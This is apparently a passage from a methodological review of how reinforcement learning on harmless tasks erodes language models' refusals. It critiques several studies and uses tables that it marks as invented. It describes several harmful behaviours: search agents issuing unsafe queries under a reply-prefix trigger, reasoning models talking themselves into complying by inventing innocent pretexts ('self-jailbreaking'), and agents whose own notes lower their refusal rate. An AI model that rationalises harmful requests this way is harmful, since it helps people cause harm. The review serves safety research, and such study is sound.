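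Refusals could seem stable for most of a training run and then drop quickly even though the reward never changed, so a late drop can have an early cause. As explained earlier, a fixed reward gap moves the log-odds of complying at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of complying. Under REINFORCE, going from 1% to 10% compliance therefore takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%. With GRPO's rescaling and large groups, it takes nearly three times as long.

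### An invented timeline

The search agent in the section on control rewards refused 92% of harmful prompts before training and 81% afterwards. Suppose its seven full-reward runs had these average results during training.

| Step | Valid tags | Task accuracy | Training attempts that refuse | Drift on harmful prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 30% | 4.0% | 0 nats | 92% |
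| 10 | 70% | 31% | 2.8% | 0.2 | 91% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 1.2% | 0.7 | 88% |
| 40 | 98% | 36% | 0.2% | 1.3 | 84% |
| 100 | 99% | 44% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 83% |
| 200 | 99% | 48% | 0.1% | 2.4 | 81% |

The model's share of valid tags was halfway to its final value by about step 14, its loss of refusals by step 28, and its accuracy by step 63. This order fits format pressure much better than an effect of learning to answer correctly. However, by step 40 refusals had also almost disappeared from training and more than half of the drift had happened, so the timeline alone doesn't separate the explanations.

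### Why the order of events isn't enough

When one change follows another during training, a third factor may have caused both. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run with a faulty training signal in which responses shortened from 511 tokens to 46 by step 58, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4%. The shorter responses were a useful warning sign, but the faulty signal could have caused both.

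The learning rate is another possible common cause. Most training programs raise it gradually at the start, which can make drift, task reward and refusals all begin to change at about the same time.

Harmful behaviour and task performance can rise together even when the weights do not change. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that refine a bank of written instructions using feedback from harmless tasks, while the model weights, system prompts and tools stay fixed. Over 100 steps, performance on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, and the agents also carried out more harmful requests.

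### Branching from a saved checkpoint

A branching experiment restarts training from a checkpoint with one factor changed and compares the result with an unchanged continuation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a pretraining version in which researchers edit some of the documents a model is about to see and repeat that part of training. They point out that a measurable effect shows the edited property is a cause, but not necessarily the only one.

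For RL, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a checkpoint shortly before refusals start to fall.
2. Restore the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the dataset and the learning-rate schedule. Keep the original reference policy, because using the checkpoint as the reference would weaken the KL penalty.
3. Continue one branch without changes. It should roughly reproduce the original curve.
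4. Continue another with one change, such as a different reward for refusals.
5. Compare the branches at a step chosen in advance, and repeat the experiment from several original runs.

Replaying RL is less exact than replaying pretraining because an RL model generates its own training data, while pretraining documents stay the same. Small differences between branches soon lead to different attempts, which is why the unchanged branch is necessary. Branches from a single run also share everything that happened before the split, so they can explain that run but don't show how a new run would behave.

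In the search-agent example, the experimenter could start three branches from step 10 of each of the seven runs and continue them to step 60. At 48 GPU-hours per full run, the 21 branches would take about 250 GPU-hours. These numbers are also invented.

| Change at step 10 | Valid tags at step 60 | Refusal rate at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 84% |
| Each refusal gets the average reward of the other attempts in its group | 97% | 90% |
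| No reward for format alone | 72% | 90% |

Removing the format reward preserved refusals, but the model trained without it also learned the tags less well, so either the new format or the penalty on refusing could have caused the original fall in refusals. Giving refusals a neutral reward separates these two causes, because the model trained that way learned the tags almost as well as the one trained with the unchanged reward and still refused 6 points more often. If the seven differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 9 points. Most of the fall after step 10 therefore came from penalizing refusals.

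Another useful test is to delay the suspected cause. If format pressure causes the main fall in refusals, switching on the format reward only at step 50 should delay that fall until after step 50.

Branching from a late checkpoint can miss a real cause, because correcting the reward may not undo what the model has already learned. The Adam optimizer also keeps a running average of past gradients, so a very short branch partly continues the original training. With a common setting, the weight on the old gradients takes about 44 steps to fall below 1%.

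Adding refusal examples at the branch point would be less informative than changing the reward. In *Safety Offset Learning*, a control trained on refusals began refusing indiscriminately, so its high safety score couldn't show whether the intended mechanism had worked.

### A search agent followed for 200 steps

Few studies plot safety across checkpoints during RL on harmless tasks. A non-exhaustive search found only one, by Yang and colleagues, and it plots the safety of search queries rather than refusals.

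The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The training questions came from two ordinary question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Combining the four models with two algorithms (PPO and GRPO) and two search systems (a local copy of Wikipedia and the web) gave 16 configurations, each trained with one seed.

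The reward was higher for exactly matching answers and valid tags. It was also higher for effective search queries, because a wrong answer in valid tags scored 0.3 instead of 0.2 if the search results contained the right answer. The KL coefficient in the main runs was 0.001, which is small compared with these differences in reward.

The researchers collected 1,170 harmful instructions from four benchmarks and used 871 of them in the main evaluation. A judge model rated refusal, the safety of the whole answer and the safety of each search query from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100. The results are therefore average scores, not refusal rates. On 100 examples, the judge's refusal scores were within one point of human ratings 92% of the time, but humans generally gave lower scores.

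In normal use with local search, Qwen 7B's refusal score was 91.8 before RL and 92.5 after. With web search, it fell from 95.8 to 91.1. Llama's scores changed by less than 2 points in both settings.

A model with a high refusal score can still make unsafe searches. After RL, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety, even in normal use. There are no matching scores for the starting models' searches, so we can't tell how much RL contributed to the low search-safety score.

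The researchers then used a trigger, either a short instruction or text placed at the start of the reply, to lead the models to search before they could decline. Search safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen 7B and 69.6% for Llama. These percentages match comparisons of each RL model with and without the trigger, although Yang and colleagues describe them as falls relative to the models before RL. Qwen's score fell from 72.3 without the trigger to 22.7 with it, a drop of about 50 points, or 68.6%.

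The starting models also scored low under the trigger, at 37.0 (Qwen) and 22.5 (Llama). The RL models scored about 30 and 18, averaged over the triggers that came before any refusal. On this rough comparison, RL lowered search safety by about 7 and 5 points, but the true differences could be larger or smaller because the two sets of scores may not use the same mix of triggers and algorithms. GRPO models did worse than PPO models, and both did worse than the starting models. The agreement across configurations makes it less likely that an unusual seed explains the result, but it doesn't measure how much each result would vary between seeds.

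The checkpoint curves cover 200 steps of GRPO for Qwen 7B and Llama. As training continued, the models answered more of the 3,610 test questions correctly, but their searches under the trigger became less safe. Each curve has only four checkpoints, so it can't show whether the decline in safety began while the models were learning the tags or later, when they were learning to search. The learning rate may also have been rising for much of this time. The main GRPO settings list 1,005 steps with a warm-up over the first 28.5%, or about 286 steps. If the 200-step runs used the same fraction, their warm-up lasted about 57 steps.

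*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides independent before-and-after evidence. Its search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after RL that rewarded only correct answers. Adding a reward for safe queries and safe, helpful answers reduced harmful answers by about 90%. But this training included harmful prompts, so its success doesn't identify what caused the original harm.

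### The search-safety direction and the penalty

Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' activations that controls the safety of searches. For Qwen, they used the same harmful requests with and without the trigger and compared activations at the start of a search. For Llama, which rarely searched without the trigger, they compared harmful and harmless requests instead. Qwen's search direction was nearly at right angles to its refusal direction, which fits the finding that searches can become less safe while refusals stay the same.

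Adding the direction to the starting models' activations raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 in Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 in Llama. By step 200 of RL, the models' activations had moved about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end as the starting models' had.

These two results seem to conflict, because the positive end of the direction represents harmful searches by definition, yet adding a positive amount made searches safer. A change of sign between the experiments could explain this. Steering also worked best at different layers (14 in Qwen and 20 in Llama) from those used for the checkpoint curves (28 in Qwen and 24 in Llama). The steering results are therefore weak evidence that the shift during training caused the less safe searches.

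The researchers next added a penalty based on the direction:

reward = task reward − λ · max(0, projection)

The projection measures how far the activation at the start of a search points in the harmful direction. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates it. λ was 16. The model processes text from left to right, so this activation depends on the question and the text before the search, but not on the search query. The penalty can therefore act only by changing what the model writes before it searches, or whether it searches.

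After 200 steps on harmless questions, the penalty had restored the search safety lost in RL. Search safety under the trigger was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the starting models' 37.0 and 22.5. The researchers report little loss of accuracy. However, the searches were still often harmful, and Llama's refusal score was about 4 points lower than before training.

This is good evidence that a model can learn the task without the usual loss of search safety, if the result holds with more seeds. It is weaker evidence that movement along this direction caused the loss, because the penalty could have separately made the model's searches more cautious, offsetting damage from some other cause. The researchers also chose λ from three values partly by its effect on search safety, which makes a good result more likely.

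The penalty runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times that of the main runs, and a batch size of 32 instead of 512. Either change could have preserved some safety, but a control run that used a random direction for the penalty helps to rule this out. The projection onto the random direction was negative for all 30,016 training searches, so the penalty was always zero. The number of searches is consistent with 200 steps at the smaller batch size, so the control was probably ordinary RL with the new settings. It recovered no search safety, which suggests that the settings alone were not responsible.

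However, this control doesn't test whether the choice of direction mattered, because its penalty never applied. Reversing the random direction would have penalized every search. A fair control would use a random direction with a threshold chosen so that the penalty applies as often as the real one and has the same average size.

For Qwen, about 65% of searches triggered the real penalty during the first 25 steps, but fewer than 1% did by step 50. This suggests splitting the run at step 50 into one branch with the penalty and one without it, at the same KL coefficient and batch size. If search safety then fell only in the branch without the penalty, the task reward would still be pushing the model toward harmful searches. If both branches stayed equally safe, the critical change probably happens in the first 50 steps, and new runs should save more checkpoints there.

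## What published studies of refusal after RL can and cannot attribute

Most published studies of refusal after RL compare the same model before and after training, and few include the control arms, branches or restored weights described so far. They can still be informative if the reader checks what each one varied.

### A checklist

1. Did the study score refusals separately from harmful answers, with the same prompts, judge and template before and after training?
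2. Did the starting model refuse often enough to have something to lose?
3. Did training improve the task score, and do the compared arms match on it?
4. Did anyone measure how often refusing earned less than complying during training?
5. Do any two arms differ only in the reward, only in β or only in the source of the data?
6. Did any run use an uninformative reward?
7. How many seeds did each arm have, and does the statistical test count trained models or individual answers?
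8. Do checkpoints, frozen weights or restored weights show when or where the change happened?
9. If the study claims no change, did it set a limit in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it?

If a study didn't measure refusals, started with a model that rarely refuses, or showed no task gain, it has not yet established a change worth explaining. The answers to the remaining questions determine which causes the study can tell apart. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, applies a similar standard to RL's benefits by treating reasoning gains as provisional until a small set of controls supports them.

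### Six RL models and two SFT models

Cho and colleagues compared six RL models with their starting models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. Three came from other groups, which had trained two SimpleRL-Zoo models on mathematics and CodeR1 on programming. Cho and colleagues trained the other three on mathematics. Two used GRPO and started from instruction-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The third used REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE, and started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To represent SFT, they chose two published reasoning models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, both built on the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

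Every model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I-BeaverTails | 1,000 | A broad range of harmful requests |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to write hate speech |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Unsafe instructions about physical risks |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Harmful questions |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Prompts on polarizing topics such as immigration |

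The HarmBench classifier labeled each answer harmful or not, and a second model, based on DeBERTa, scored harmfulness from 0 to 4. Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model on the same prompts, using a paired t-test for the scores and Newcombe's interval for the rates of answers labeled harmful.

Pooled over all prompts and pairs, the harmful rate fell by 0.032 after RL (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041) and rose by 0.2475 after SFT (0.227 to 0.267). The average harmfulness score fell by 0.019 after RL and rose by 0.828 after SFT. Cho and colleagues concluded that RL with automatically checkable rewards maintains safety.

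### Rechecking the average

The paper also lists each model's results on each dataset, so a reader can recalculate the pooled changes. Weighting each dataset by its number of prompts gives −0.033 for RL and +0.248 for SFT, which matches the published figures within rounding. The next table shows each pair separately, with changes in harmful rate and MATH-500 accuracy in percentage points.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful rate | Harmfulness score | MATH-500 accuracy |
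|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | +2.6 | −0.06 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | −8.8 | −0.04 | +16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | −20.4 | −0.09 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code (CodeR1) | +0.6 | −0.21 | Not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | +2.3 | +0.09 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | +4.0 | +0.19 | +0.6 |
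| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | +15.2 | +0.60 | +11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | +34.3 | +1.05 | +10.0 |

The harmful rate rose in four of the six RL pairs. The average change across all six is −3.3 points, but it is +2.4 without the two pairs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If every answer is treated as independent, +2.4 is about three standard errors above zero.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor model for studying the loss of refusals. Before RL, it gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the I-BeaverTails prompts, compared with 14.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it had few refusals to lose. Training with REINFORCE++ lowered that rate to 38.0%, but the model's average harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have become less coherent rather than more cautious. The paper reports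 no refusal rates that could show which happened.

The clearest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, whose harmful rate on I-BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%, or about 3.9 unpaired standard errors. This rise would remain significant after correcting for all 30 combinations of RL pair and dataset. The second judge's score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35, or about 4.8 standard errors. On the other four datasets the harmful rate rose or fell by at most 2.5 points, but each has only 40 to 178 prompts, so a rise of 6 points could easily have gone undetected.

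### What the statistical tests can show

The published p-value for the RL change in harmful rate is 1.000, from a one-sided test for an increase. Such a test gives a p-value above 0.5 whenever the average harmful rate falls, so this result is not overwhelming evidence of safety. Supporting a claim of no loss would have required an equivalence test, as explained earlier.

The narrow confidence interval is also calculated as if each answer were a separate piece of evidence about RL. If the six trained models are the independent units, the average change is still −3.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −13 to +7. Even that interval is too narrow, because some of the six models were trained from the same starting model. The paper doesn't report runs with different seeds, so the 32-billion-parameter result is strong evidence that this model became more harmful on I-BeaverTails, but much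 weaker evidence about what another run would produce.

### Differences between the RL and SFT arms

A fair comparison of RL with SFT would use only the models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Among these, the harmful rate still rose much less after RL (4.0 points) than after SFT (15.2 and 34.3 points). But the RL model had barely improved at math. Its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME24, a 30-problem competition test, which is a gain of one problem. The SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, reached 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME24.

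The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model didn't clearly improve at mathematics either. The two SimpleRL-Zoo models did, but they were trained from models that didn't refuse reliably. CodeR1 may well have improved at programming, but the paper lists no accuracy for it. The study therefore has no run in which a model that usually refused demonstrably learned a lot through RL. Chen and colleagues found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL even at similar task gains, so some of the gap would probably remain if task gains were matched, but results from these models aren't enough to estimate how much.

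The SFT models also learned from different data. OpenThinker's dataset contains about 114,000 examples, while s1.1 learned from about 1,000 and became harmful more than twice as often. The choice of examples can evidently matter a great deal within SFT. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT to verifiable rewards, but no arm varied how verifiable the reward was. Testing this attribution would take an RL run on the same prompts with, for example, a learned reward model in place of the answer checker.

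The ablations have similar problems. The comparison of GRPO with REINFORCE++ uses a model from another group for GRPO, and so does the comparison of code with mathematics. In the comparison of model sizes, the penalty coefficient β was ten times as high for the larger model. That model also had the larger rise in harmful answers, but because size and β changed together, the result is not evidence about the effect of either.

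### The template and two inconsistencies

Cho and colleagues tested every model without a system message and began each answer with "Let's think step by step." They chose this setup because it prompts reasoning without any cue that might suppress harmful answers. This is a reasonable stress test, but the fixed opening and the unfamiliar template can both suppress refusals. The instruction-tuned models may therefore start with a higher rate of harmful answers than in normal use, which leaves less room for that rate to rise.

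They also tried a blank template on the 32-billion-parameter RL model, and the scores changed, but they didn't repeat the before-and-after comparison with each model's own template. A change of setting can easily have a larger effect than the training in question. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* switched thinking on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers in all four, by 1.7 to 9.1 points.

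The paper is inconsistent on two details. The main text gives the training data as grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), while the appendix gives the harder MATH dataset. The paper also lists the REINFORCE++ model under Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one place and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another. If the starting model were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that pair's harmful rate would have risen by 25 points and the pooled change would be +4.3, reversing the main result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much more likely, because its arithmetic accuracy is close to the trained model's (65.6% and 66.2%) and only that pairing reproduces the published average.

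### What holds up

CodeR1 is the best evidence for Cho and colleagues' conclusion. It started from an instruction-tuned model, and its harmful rate on I-BeaverTails rose only from 14.3% to 14.9%. The second judge gave it lower harmfulness scores on all five datasets. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics run rose by 2.3 points overall, which could be due to chance. The largest rise after RL was only about a quarter of OpenThinker's. The second judge's scores for the four pairs without Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely changed on average (+0.002).

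The covariance result also gives a reason to expect little change when safety and task success are unrelated, though only on the training prompts. The study supports the claim that these RL runs did much less damage than these two SFT recipes. It doesn't show that RL leaves refusals intact in general, and it can't establish whether the difference came from the reward, the data, the KL penalty or how much each model learned.

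### Agents trained on demonstrations

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, to train agents on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and programming. They measured success on harmless tasks, and completion and refusal of harmful ones, before and after training. The paper is easy to miscite as evidence against RL because the study involved agents.

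| Domain and model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| Web, GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Web, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Code, GLM-4-9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
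| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Code, Gemini-2.0-flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Completion of harmful tasks rose in every row, but refusals did not always fall. On the web tasks, Qwen refused more often after training and also completed four times as many harmful tasks. Much of its apparent safety before training came from its inability to do the tasks, since it neither refused nor completed 82.5% of the harmful ones. After training, that share fell to 30.2%.

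The web percentages are consistent with a test of 63 harmful tasks, so Qwen's extra refusals amount to six tasks and may be due to chance. Llama's fall from 20 refusals to 5 is harder to dismiss as chance. But elsewhere the paper reports 76.2% harmful completions and no refusals for the fine-tuned Llama agent on the web test, so Llama's exact figures are uncertain too.

Hahm and colleagues also looked at how refusals begin. In the original Llama model, every refusal on the web test opened with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the most probable opening tokens were the start of an action. When the researchers forced the fine-tuned agent to open with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. On code, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%.

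A change in the form of the reply could explain these results, at least on the web tasks. Off-policy data and a lack of refusal examples could also explain them, because the demonstrations didn't come from the agents themselves and contained no harmful requests. An RL arm on the same tasks could test whether training on the agents' own attempts would have weakened refusals less.

### Self-training on code

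Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of refusals falling after RL on tasks that weren't chosen to be harmful, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model writes programming problems and learns by solving them. On RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% for the 7-billion-parameter coding model and from 32.5% to 5.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Safety on HarmBench also declined.

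The researchers repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed curves decline gradually over the whole run, which fits accumulating drift better than an early change of format, although smoothing can make a sudden fall look gradual.

The starting models again limit the conclusion, because a model that refuses fewer than a third of requests for malicious code has only weak safety training. Absolute-Zero also lets the model choose its own training problems, some of which could resemble malicious code. If they did, the reward would have favoured compliance directly. Checking this would require the saved problems and the model's attempts at them.

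Another experiment in the same paper shows that an agent can refuse less often without any training. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model summarized strategies from its earlier work, and its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when those summaries were added to its prompt. If an agent both trains and accumulates notes, either could reduce its refusals, so agents also need to be tested with unchanged weights.

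### Reasoning models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested published reasoning models on the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. Before reasoning training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the prompts, and afterward they complied with 60% to 95%. Two of the model series, UniReason and Nemotron, were trained to reason with RL alone. These results seem to contradict those of Cho and colleagues.

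Part of the difference may come from scoring. Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so mildly harmful answers may count, whereas the HarmBench classifier counts only unambiguous harm. The setups also differ, because Yong and Bach let each model think for 500 tokens and used its developers' recommended system prompt. The published models differ in size, data and training history, so comparing them by the label "RL only" doesn't isolate the effect of RL. A model with that label may also have started from a checkpoint that had already lost refusals.

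In their written thinking, the models often recognized that a request was harmful and then invented an innocent reason for it, such as a security professional testing a shop's defences. This happened in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful harmful answers, so other causes must account for the rest. All the reasoning models still classified at least 95% of the prompts as unsafe when asked directly.

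To study the mechanism, Yong and Bach used s1.1-7B, an SFT model. Its activations had moved towards compliance, and sentences that excused a request lowered its internal measure of harmfulness. Raising that measure restored some refusals. This is useful evidence about s1.1-7B, but the RL-only models may have changed in another way. Adding 50 safety examples to the training data restored refusals to more than 95%, but that recovery doesn't show why refusals fell.

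### Safety scores at each stage of Olmo 3

Developers' reports help most when they give safety scores after each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, does this for the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The model's HarmBench safety score was 67.8 after SFT, 72.7 after preference training (DPO) and 75.4 after RL, the final stage.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* later tested the released checkpoints on SORRY-Bench with a different judge. It also found fewer unsafe answers after RL than after DPO. But it found that DPO had made the Think model less safe, whereas the developers' HarmBench scores improved at that stage. Changing the benchmark and judge therefore reversed the direction of DPO's measured effect on safety.

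The audit also covered five models that the developers trained with RL from the base model, without SFT first. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts.

| RL training | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixed tasks | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

This 45-point range is the strongest sign in these studies that the effect of RL depends on what it rewards, but the runs differ in both data and objectives, so the audit does not identify a single cause. It measured unsafe answers, which can fall without any rise in refusals. The mathematics run gave 3.9 points fewer unsafe answers than the base model on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points more on AILuminate, though neither difference is clearly larger than chance.

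The *Beam Model Technical Report*, discussed earlier, can't show what task rewards do by themselves, because its RL also rewarded refusals.

### Which factors the studies varied

In this table, "mixed" means a factor changed together with something else, so its effect can't be isolated. "Not varied" means the study made no comparison on that factor.

| Study | Task-refusal conflict | β | Data source | Control rewards | Seeds | Checkpoints | Frozen parameters |
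|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Unreported | Mixed with model size | Mixed with training method | None | Unreported | Final only | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Unreported | Fixed at 0.001 in main runs | Fixed, on-policy | None | One per configuration | Varied, four per curve | None |
| Shao, Ren and colleagues (Absolute-Zero) | Unreported | Not varied | Fixed, self-generated | None | One model per setting | Varied, every 10 steps | None |
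| Yong and Bach | Unreported | Mixed | Mixed | None | One released model each | Final only | None |
| *Olmo 3* and its audit | Mixed with task | Not varied | Mixed with training stage | None | One released model each | Stages only | None |
| Hahm and colleagues | Unreported | No RL | Fixed, demonstrations | No RL | One result per model | Final only | None |

None of these studies varied β, the data source or the amount of conflict on its own and then measured refusals. Chen and colleagues varied β and the data source, but they reported their two safety tests only as part of an average with other tasks. The frozen-parameter column is empty because the freezing experiments described earlier used SFT rather than RL.

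### How opposite findings can both be right

Each study measured the effect of RL at one combination of these factors, and the effect probably differs between combinations. In the invented 2×2 experiment described earlier, removing the KL penalty did much more damage when training also contained task-refusal conflict. If one group trained only the arms without conflict and another trained only the arms with it, the first would report that RL is fairly safe and the second would report serious damage. Both would have measured correctly, but neither could explain the other's result without knowing how much conflict its own training contained.

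The studies also measured different behaviour. Yang and colleagues found stable refusals in ordinary use but unsafe searches under a trigger, so whether even one model's refusals look stable can depend on the test. Cho and colleagues' prompts cover hate speech, physical danger and many other topics far from programming, whereas RedCode-Gen consists of requests for malicious code. RL on code could plausibly weaken refusals of harmful programming requests without affecting refusals of hate speech. That would explain why refusals stayed stable in CodeR1 but collapsed in the Absolute-Zero models. Differences in the starting models could explain this equally well, since CodeR1 began with a model that had been trained to refuse.

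An experimenter could separate these two explanations without any new training, because both sets of models are public. The experiment would test CodeR1, the Absolute-Zero models and all their starting models on both RedCode-Gen and I-BeaverTails, with one template and one judge. If CodeR1 also stopped refusing requests for malicious code, the choice of test would explain much of the disagreement. If it kept refusing them, the next possible causes to check would be the starting models and the problems that Absolute-Zero generated for itself.
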